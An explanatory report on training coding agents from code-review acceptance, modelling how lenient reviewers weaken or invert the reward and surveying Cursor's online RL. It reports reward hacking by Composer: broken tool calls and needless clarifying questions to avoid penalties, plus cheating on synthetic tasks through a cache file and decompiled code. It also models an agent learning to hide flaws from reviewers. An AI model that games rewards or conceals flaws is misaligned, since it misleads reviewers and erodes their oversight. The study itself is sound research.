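# Training coding agents on merge acceptance when reviewers grow lenient

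## How does a code review decision become a training reward?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs commands and submits finished changes. Software teams usually review these changes before adding them to their product. The agent opens a pull request (PR), which is a proposed set of code changes, and a person reads it and decides whether to accept it. Accepting a PR is called merging, and it makes the changes part of the project's code.

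Companies that train coding agents can use code review decisions as feedback, treating accepted work as good and rejected work as bad. An acceptance signal is any record that a person accepted the agent's work, such as a merge, an approval or an edit that a user keeps. How much an agent can learn from these signals depends on how carefully people check the work before accepting it.

### One pull request, from task to merge

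Suppose a web shop's monthly sales export crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter. A developer describes the problem in the project's issue list and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets its own temporary development environment, where it can explore the code, change files and run automated tests. It edits the code on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, and GitHub does not let it write directly to the main branch.

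Automated tests are small programs that run the project's code and check the result. One might export an order from a customer named Zoë and fail if the export crashes. Once the agent has a fix, it opens a pull request with a description of the changes and asks for a review.

GitHub reviewers can comment, approve, or request changes. If a reviewer requests changes, the agent can revise its work and submit it again. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that a project can require at least one approval, passing automated checks, or both before a merge. Where a project requires approvals, the person Copilot asks for a review cannot meet that requirement alone. A second reviewer has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

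In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 567 pull requests (PRs) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers (the people who run a project) merged 83.8% of them, and the median time to merge was 1.23 hours. Of the merged PRs, 45.1% needed further changes first, so "merged" covers both work accepted unchanged and work that somebody had to fix.

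Now suppose the agent's fix for the shop is a bad one that catches the error and skips the customer. The export no longer crashes and the test passes, but the monthly totals are too low, without any warning. A reviewer who reads the new lines carefully will probably notice the problem, but one in a hurry may approve the change. The project's records would then show a merged pull request, just as they would for a proper fix.

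### How a reward changes the agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its attempts at a problem a score, called the reward. It is part of what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, the stage that makes a general language model more useful for particular tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) outlines the procedure for the coding agent made by Cursor, a code editor company. The trainer samples a problem, lets the agent make several separate attempts at it, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) according to the quality of the solutions.

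The weights change according to the gap between an attempt's reward and the group's average, which Lambert calls the advantage. If four attempts at the export bug earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25, so the update makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. The change in the weights θ is proportional to A · ∇θ log πθ(attempt | task), where A is the advantage, πθ is the probability that the model with weights θ produces the attempt, and the gradient ∇θ points in the direction that raises this probability. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

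Reviewers normally see one attempt at a task, not four, so a trainer who uses live decisions has to get the average from elsewhere, such as a batch of other tasks. A batch average is one of the simplest baselines Lambert lists. Either way, the calculation includes only the reward and not the reason for it, so if a reviewer merges the fix that skips customers, the update reinforces skipping customers.

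### Three sources of reward

Automated tests are the most mechanical source of reward and leave little room for judgement. In the training recipe in *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, the trainer resets the project to its original state in a fresh container, applies the agent's changes, restores the protected test files so that the agent cannot gain by editing them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that previously failed now passes and every test that previously passed still does, and 0 otherwise.

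Many pull requests lack such tests. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) collected 610,804 pull requests from well-known Python projects and filtered them for small, clearly described fixes. Only 28% of those that qualified came with corresponding tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that the tests in a pull request often check one specific change, so they can fail a valid solution that takes another approach. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SWE-RM* that test results cannot effectively rank two attempts that both pass.

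A learned model of human ratings gives finer scores. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, developers start from a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between its outputs, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores new outputs during reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues build a model that scores code this way without running it. But a reward model also learns to reward whatever raters happen to like. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, validated a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive can reinforce such behaviour.

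Live acceptance signals reward the agent based on the choices of people using it for their own work. In the open-source recipe in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the agent suggests code, the user accepts or rejects it, and that choice is the reward. The trainer updates the model, sends it back to users, and deploys the new version if its acceptance rate beats the old one's. Acceptance is therefore both the training reward and the test of whether training worked. Cursor runs a commercial system of this type, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it can ship a new version every five hours.

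One source can also be used to train another. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator, or critic, partly on whether pull requests were merged, and they propose it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. They call the merge label "coarse and noisy". One pull request may combine work from several requests to the agent, and all of that work gets the same label, even if some of it was later overwritten. Their finer alternative, code survival, is the share of lines from one piece of the agent's work that remain in the final merged change. It separated good work from bad more reliably than merges did, but it still depends on what people accept.

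### What acceptance offers that tests do not

Merge decisions are attractive as a reward partly because they are plentiful. Nobody has to write a test or pay a rater to learn whether a maintainer merged something, and Jackson and colleagues write of extracting a training signal from trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But when Wang and colleagues divided 38,241 real conversations with a coding agent into about 152,000 units of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's finish, they could attach a merge outcome to only 6% of them.

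The tasks are also real. In Cursor's comparison, tasks from its own engineers' sessions required a median of 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and came with much shorter descriptions. Trainers can build larger and vaguer artificial tasks, but they would still have to simulate the person giving the instructions, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of a coding environment to imitate.

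The best argument for acceptance signals is that reviewers care about things that tests leave out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem. A reviewer's decision can therefore carry a good deal of information that a test result lacks. However, the figure doesn't show what current agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

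### The reviewer as a fallible classifier

Reviewers' decisions contain errors. For training purposes, a reviewer is a classifier that accepts or rejects code changes, and its accuracy is described by two rates. The true-accept rate, a, is the share of correct changes that reviewers accept, and the false-accept rate, f, is the share of flawed changes that they accept. A perfect reviewer would have a = 1 and f = 0, while a reviewer who accepted every change would have a = 1 and f = 1.

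METR's experiment gives a rough estimate of *a*. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and they accepted about 68% of them. If all those changes were correct, *a* was about 0.68. It may well be higher in everyday work, since the maintainers had to judge old issues without their usual automated checks, and they rated most of these changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

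Correct work is also rejected for reasons unrelated to the code. Of the 92 rejected pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, 12% were rejected in favor of another solution and 64% were closed without explanation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that Tsay and colleagues studied 659,501 pull requests in 2014 and found that an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did.

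If a and f stayed fixed, these errors would have a known size, but they become a more serious problem when the rates change. Reviewer leniency means a rise in f, the false-accept rate, whatever the cause. It can come from fatigue, a longer queue, growing trust, or flaws that have become harder to spot. The term implies no blame, and it doesn't cover every rise in approvals. A reviewer who stops blocking correct changes over matters of taste raises a, which improves the signal.

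Leniency leads to label drift, a change over time in what a label such as "merged" indicates about the work. A merge from a month when reviewers caught most flaws is better evidence of correct code than one from a month when they caught few, provided the submissions were equally good, but both enter the training data as a 1. METR raises the related possibility that maintainers' standards will shift substantially as agents write and review more code.

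Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A merge is decent evidence that a competent person found the code acceptable, as long as nobody trains on merges. Training an agent to raise its merge rate rewards anything that makes a merge more likely, including making flaws harder to notice.

Jackson and colleagues counter that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark, so a model has more trouble getting away with a trick. This is true of flaws that users soon run into, but the shop's missing customers might go unnoticed until someone compares the export with the bank statement.

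### The feedback loop

These pieces form a loop with four links. Researchers have mostly studied the links separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Acceptance trains the agent. This link is the best documented, because Jackson and colleagues and RLinf describe working systems. Both take their rewards from users' responses to edits or suggestions, which are smaller decisions than a merge.
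2. The agent's output changes what reviewers see. Watanabe and colleagues found that the agent-made pull requests had a median description of 355 words, against 56 for human ones, and added twice as many lines. Agents' work therefore looks different to a reviewer, but the comparison cannot tell whether training on acceptance made it so.
3. Reviewers look less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half, while comments on the code became fewer. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved and earned some of the extra approvals.
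4. The changed decisions become the next rewards. This follows from the design of any system that keeps training on fresh decisions, and at one new version every five hours a shift in reviewing could reach the model the same day. It remains an inference from the design. To observe it, someone would have to follow one agent and its reviewers through many rounds of training, with a measure of code quality that does not depend on the reviewers.

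## What does an agent learn when reviewers become easier to satisfy?

The true-accept rate, a, and the false-accept rate, f, are enough to work out how leniency changes the reward. The model below uses hypothetical numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### One agent, two kinds of review

Let p be the share of an agent's changes that are correct. The merge rate is then

m = pa + (1 − p)f

and the share of merges that are correct is pa/m.

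If an agent with p = 0.60 submits 100 pull requests to strict reviewers with a = 0.90 and f = 0.20, the reviewers merge 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 flawed ones. The merge rate is 62%, and 87% of the merged changes are correct.

Now the reviewers become more lenient, with a = 0.97 and f = 0.50. They merge 58 of the correct changes and 20 of the flawed ones, so the merge rate rises to 78% while the share of merges that are correct falls to 74%. The agent has not changed, but the merge rate alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the agent improved. To reach 78% under strict review, the agent would have had to get 83% of its changes right, and 96% of its merges would then have been correct.

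### Uniform leniency weakens the signal

If a merge earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, the agent's expected reward is simply its merge rate, which can be rearranged as

expected reward = f + (a − f)p.

The first term, f, is a bonus that every submission gets, whether correct or flawed. It doesn't affect what the agent learns, because training subtracts the average reward. The agent learns from the gap a − f, which is how much being correct raises a change's chance of being merged. This gap is 0.70 under strict review and 0.47 under lenient review, so correct work still earns more reward than flawed work, but by a smaller margin. If reviewers become more lenient toward all kinds of flaws equally, the incentive reverses only if f exceeds a.

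Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how it drives GRPO, a common method for training on groups of attempts. Rewritten for the share of correct answers, their equation is

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model gets better or worse, and its size affects only the speed. By their estimate a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed compared with a perfect reward. On the same scaling, the slide from 0.70 to 0.47 would lengthen training by about half. The equation gives the direction at one moment, and Rad and colleagues note that both error rates may drift as training goes on.

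To test this, they trained a small language model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a checker similar to the lenient reviewers above. When the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs, raising its false-accept rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. That comparison uses one run per setting and the highest score from each run.

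*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one of them, the model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. False accepts, the errors that leniency adds, also did more harm than false rejections. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

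All of these experiments replaced the reviewer with a program, so they address the first link of the feedback loop, which is how acceptance affects the agent's training. They also assume that errors are random, which means an agent cannot learn to cause them.

### Leniency that the agent can exploit

Reviewers' mistakes probably follow a pattern. A hurried reviewer is more likely to approve a flawed change if it comes with a confident description, tidy formatting and passing tests, and the agent controls all of these.

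Suppose the agent has two ways of working, called policies. The "careful" policy is the one above, with p = 0.60. Under the "polished" policy, the agent focuses on how its changes look, and only 45% of them are correct. The flaws are harder to spot, so reviewers accept 30% of the flawed changes under strict review and 85% under lenient review. Reviewers accept correct work from both policies at the same rate.

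| Policy | Correct changes (p) | False-accept rate, strict | Reward, strict | False-accept rate, lenient | Reward, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Polished | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Strict review rewards careful work more than polish, while lenient review does the reverse. If the agent makes careful and polished attempts equally often under lenient review, the average reward is about 0.84. Polished attempts then have an advantage of about +0.06 and careful ones about −0.06, so every update makes polished attempts more likely. By the time the agent makes only polished attempts, the merge rate has risen from 78% to 90%, but the share of merges that are correct has fallen from 74% to 48%.

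Switching to the polished policy increases total merges when reviewers are lenient. Out of 100 pull requests, the policy produces 15 fewer correct changes, nearly all of which reviewers would have merged, but gets about 27 more flawed changes merged. Under strict review, the same switch would reduce total merges, adding fewer than 9 flawed ones and losing more than 13 correct ones.

Polish can overtake careful work before reviewers become fully lenient. If their rates move steadily from the strict values to the lenient ones, this happens about 30% of the way, when the false-accept rate for careful work has risen only from 0.20 to 0.29. The average gap would not reveal this. Even at the lenient end, reviewers accept correct polished changes more often than flawed ones (0.97 against 0.85), and the overall J is about 0.27 with an equal mix of the two policies. A team that looked only at the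 sign of J would therefore conclude that training was on course.

In the merge-rate formula, one more percentage point of correct changes adds a − f points to the merge rate, while one more point on the false-accept rate adds 1 − p. Under strict review, these gains are 0.70 and 0.40 points. Under lenient review, they are 0.47 and 0.40, so getting flaws past the reviewer raises the merge rate almost as much, point for point, as avoiding them. An agent that is already right 95% of the time has much less to gain from concealing flaws, because only 5% of its changes have any.

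Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable errors directly. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final performance. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word, right or wrong.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it and kept reasoning more or less properly. But every answer then earned full reward, which left the model little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

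Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(yᵢ)

Here Sₜ is the set of answers containing the trigger t, and A* is the advantage each answer would have received from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. Common triggers led to a plateau when C(t) was positive and to collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) disappeared during training.

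By this measure, polish resembles "python" more than "Certainly". When the two policies are used equally often, 52.5% of all changes are correct but only 45% of polished ones are, so polish has a negative conditional advantage. Polish is probably not rare either, judging by the long descriptions in agents' pull requests. The parallel is loose, though, because the polished policy is still right 45% of the time and a human reviewer is less predictable than a word filter. Gupta and Joshi note that a trigger that worked only half the time went unexploited.

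Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues is evidence against relying on an average error rate. They first let the checker accept wrong answers close to the true value on either side, then halved the range so that only errors on one side passed. The second checker started with a lower false-accept rate but gave worse results, apparently because it trained the model to miss consistently in one direction.

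A leaky check does not always end this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined existing false accepts in a widely used set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leak inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. The wrong programs that passed looked like honest attempts and had no common feature for the model to learn. Lenient code review could be as harmless if the flaws that get through share no feature that an agent could learn to produce.

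### A lower bar or a worse eye

Reviewers can pass more flaws because they ask for less before approving, or because they have become worse at telling good code from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates these causes. It treats a reviewer's impression of each change as a score, with higher scores for changes that look better. In the model, the scores of correct changes and of flawed changes each follow a bell curve. The curves overlap, but correct changes score higher on average.

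The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it measures discernment. The criterion, c, is the reviewer's bar for approval, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Then

a = Φ(d′/2 − c) and f = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows what happens to the agent with p = 0.60. The gaps come from unrounded rates.

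| Reviewer | d′ | c | a | f | a − f | Merge rate | Merges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 57% | 89% |
| Lower bar | 2 | −0.7 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 73% | 79% |
| Lower bar, weaker discernment | 1 | −0.7 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 76% | 70% |

Lowering the bar raises the merge rate by 16 points but narrows the gap only modestly. If reviewers also become less discerning, the merge rate barely changes, but the gap shrinks by nearly half. As long as d′ is positive, a stays above f however low the bar goes, so uniformly lowering the bar cannot by itself reverse the incentive.

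Asking reviewers to be tougher makes them accept less work, but it doesn't make them better at telling correct work from incorrect work. If the reviewer in the last row went back to c = 0, the false-accept rate would fall from 0.58 to 0.31, but the true-accept rate would also fall, from 0.88 to 0.69. Because this reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart, accepting less incorrect work would mean rejecting more correct work.

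We can work backwards with the same formulas to get d′ for the careful and polished policies. As review becomes lenient, d′ falls from about 2.1 to 1.9 for careful work and from 1.8 to 0.8 for polished work. If reviewers had only lowered their bar and kept their original d′ for each kind of work, careful work would still have earned slightly more, 0.74 against 0.73. An even lower bar would eventually put polished work ahead, but only by about a point. In this example, nearly all of the damage comes from reviewers becoming less able to tell good polished work from bad.

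Discernment can also fall without any change in the reviewer, because the agent's flaws become subtler. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker accepted 32% of a weak model's incorrect answers and 83% of a strong model's. This result concerns the loop's second link, from the agent's output to what the reviewer sees, but the reviewer was again a program.

### Rare flaws are easier to miss

When an agent makes fewer mistakes, that alone may make reviewers less likely to catch the ones that remain. The evidence comes from experiments on searching and monitoring, and bears on the third link, how closely people look. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Earlier research on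 monitoring had found a similar effect, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that those observers were watching for brief signals. In screening, the image stays up until the viewer moves on, as code does in a review.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded considerably more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. A reviewer's target is a flaw, so a reviewer who demands more evidence before reporting one approves work more easily. The true effect may be smaller, since shifts tended to be larger in small studies, a common sign of publication bias.

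Experts also show the effect in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity was not the only difference, because the second reading took place in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were in a study.

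People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly catches missing error handling might still overlook a kind of security flaw that turns up once a year.

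*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff (2007), was the main challenge to the 2005 result. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people had seen many of the missed targets but pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They let half of their 20 participants take back their last answer. Without that option, misses rose from 10% to 31% as targets became rare. With it, misses reached only 10%. However, participants took less than three seconds per image, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, by Fleck and Mitroff's own figures. A hasty key press is therefore a poor explanation for the cancers that Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed, or for the approval of a pull request that someone spent ten minutes on.

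Later work disputes the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If they are right, reviewers may stop paying attention without lowering their standards. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

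Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. A reviewer who behaved this way would object to smaller and smaller problems as the agent improved. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* suggests that feedback partly determines which effect occurs. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to miss more rare targets, and Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift with such feedback. Code reviewers seldom hear anything after a good approval, so their situation is closer to the conditions where the effect is weaker. It would be unwise to apply the laboratory numbers to code review.

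Even a strong effect need not mean more bad code. At the miss rates in the 2005 experiment, 1,000 images would produce 35 misses if half of them contained targets and 3 if 1% did. Likewise, if the agent in the model improved to p = 0.95 and its reviewers became lenient, 97% of its merges would still be correct. But the leniency would harm training, because reviewers would reward half of the mistakes the agent still has to unlearn.

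### When the loop feeds itself

Whether leniency keeps growing depends largely on whether flawed merges come back to haunt the people who approved them. One more equation, also illustrative, shows the balance. Suppose the false-accept rate creeps up by h each month as reviewers get used to the agent, and falls again when merged flaws cause visible trouble:

new f = f + h − k · v · (1 − p) · f

Here v is the share of flawed merges that fail visibly, and k is how strongly reviewers react. The false-accept rate f settles where the two effects cancel, at f = h / (kv(1 − p)). With h = 0.02, k = 0.5, v = 0.4 and p = 0.60, f is 0.25. If only 10% of flawed merges fail visibly, f rises to 1 and reviewers accept everything.

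Improving the agent from p = 0.60 to 0.90 also raises f to 1, because failures become too rare to keep reviewers alert. In both cases, 10 out of every 100 pull requests are flawed and get merged. In this simple model, reviewers relax just enough to cancel out the agent's improvement. Real reviewers may not offset it so exactly, but the model shows why a better agent may not lead to fewer bad merges.

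Some evidence suggests that visible failures restore attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a participant recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. Participants also adjusted their effort to the stakes, which would protect important code better than trivial code. Fleck and Mitroff found a similar, smaller effect in which people slowed down by about 0.16 seconds just after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them of the mistake. Interviews cannot establish how long the extra attention lasts.

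A high volume of reviews makes recovery harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. More requests lead to more checks but also more fatigue. In the paper's demonstration with AI agents, safety was highest when the system sent people only some of the risky actions. A team that responds to a bad merge by demanding more reviews from the same people could therefore raise f.

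In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents wears down the skills that oversight requires, and that training on the resulting feedback may then reinforce the poorer oversight. They call this loop "potential", and their position paper draws together earlier research.

A visible failure can make reviewers stricter, but if it takes weeks to appear, an agent that updates every few hours will have trained on many lenient approvals by then. A runaway loop also requires the agent to find something worth exploiting. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs trained against the same flawed AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, while the other 5 did not.

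Visible failures also make reviewers stricter about only some kinds of flaw. If the web shop's export crashes after a merge, the reviewers will look for crashes next time, and changes that crash will stop earning rewards. But if the export silently leaves out customers, nobody learns to look for that, and changes with that flaw keep earning the same reward. Over many rounds, this could teach the agent to prefer flaws that go unnoticed after the merge.

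## Which coding products learn from user acceptance, and what went wrong?

Cursor has published more than other companies about training on what users accept. It started with Tab, an editor feature that predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it. The developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab is far simpler than a coding agent, but it is a clear example of how a company can turn acceptance into a reward.

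### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, producing more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that at many of those moments even a perfect model could not predict what the user will do next. Wrong suggestions break the user's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

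In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If q is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25.

This is positive only when q is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion below that point. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code. GitHub Copilot had earlier used a separate filter, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar. A small model scored each moment on 11 features, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

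Each round of training needs user reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If Tab had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted about the same number (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They got fewer unwanted suggestions, which is an improvement, but the figures do not show that the accepted code got better.

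Leniency also has a different effect when the model can stay silent. In the earlier model of pull requests, the false-accept rate f gave every submission the same bonus, which training cancelled out. Tab gets the bonus only if it shows something. With the same invented rates, a suggestion that is certainly flawed has an expected reward of −0.05 when users accept 20% of flawed suggestions, so showing nothing is better. When they accept 50%, the expected reward is +0.25. Once f passes 25%, the model does better by always suggesting something, even if it has nothing correct to suggest. A coding agent that could choose whether to open a pull request would have the same incentive under a similar reward.

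### One cycle of Composer training

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights and runs the new version through test suites, including its own benchmark. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle.

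The five-hour cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with the short cycle, they found the signal noisy and needed large batches to see progress.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving them to different users over the same period. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no underlying rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how much difference users would notice.

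The two groups in an A/B test use the product at the same time, so a general rise in leniency should affect both and cannot easily explain the difference between them. But the test can still favour a version whose flaws are harder to see. In the earlier example with lenient reviewers, it would have picked the polished agent over the careful one.

Cursor's test suites offer some protection. The polished agent got fewer of its changes right, and a decent benchmark should show a drop of 15 percentage points. A decline limited to things the tests don't cover could still go unnoticed.

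### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the agent learned to make broken calls even though the trainer threw those examples away, but the cause was probably the penalty for failed attempts at hard tasks. Each time the agent made a proper attempt and failed, the penalty made such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the agent's possible actions add up to one, so the alternatives became more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

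In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however often the agent did it. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function.

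Both hacks let the agent opt out of trying. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of −0.4, so an option worth 0 is better. Cursor had created such an option on purpose in Tab and two by accident in Composer.

A company that trained on merges would need to decide how to treat pull requests that nobody reviews or that the agent withdraws. If it left them out of the data, the agent could learn to withdraw doubtful work before anyone rejected it. This would raise the merge rate while leaving some tasks undone.

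### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes feedback. But they think each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because they expect users to be less forgiving than a benchmark.

Their own examples support this only in part. Anyone using Composer could see that it was asking questions instead of editing, and users' responses were already part of the reward. The habit still earned a good reward for a while and spread, because Cursor's method of converting those responses into a number was flawed. Cursor's staff noticed the habit only through monitoring.

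Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but a reward based on users' responses may not meet that condition, because it can capture only what users notice and react to. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a developer may well find out that the program doesn't start, but probably not that its sales export leaves out customers. Edit persistence can cover a longer period, but flawed code also persists if nobody notices the flaw.

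Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, likewise considers users' judgements fairly robust, because they reflect whether the work was useful. But it thinks prolonged training on an imperfect measure inevitably leads to reward hacking, and concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve. Both companies expect to make repeated repairs. Cursor's account works well for flaws that prompt a complaint or show up in monitoring, but nobody knows to repair the others.

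Signals that arrive later than acceptance might help. ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, a summary of a discussion among Cursor's team, lists several that the team considered, including whether code stays after the user accepts it, whether the user switches to another model and whether the user stops using the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up ratings, which come only from people who choose to give them and which have encouraged flattery in chatbots. If a user leaves Cursor after a month of hidden bugs, it would be very hard to trace that signal to a particular edit.

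Cursor later reported that it ran the main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 in simulations of real sessions, rewarding correct, concise code and good behaviour. During training, the model started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards as needed.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training with 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind, the trainer removes a feature from a codebase and asks the model to rebuild it, with tests as the reward. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools, so cheating in a simulation can be caught too.

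Neither report gives new results from live feedback. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their work together. The announcement is about computing power and cheaper models but does not mention learning from users.

### Other products, other measures

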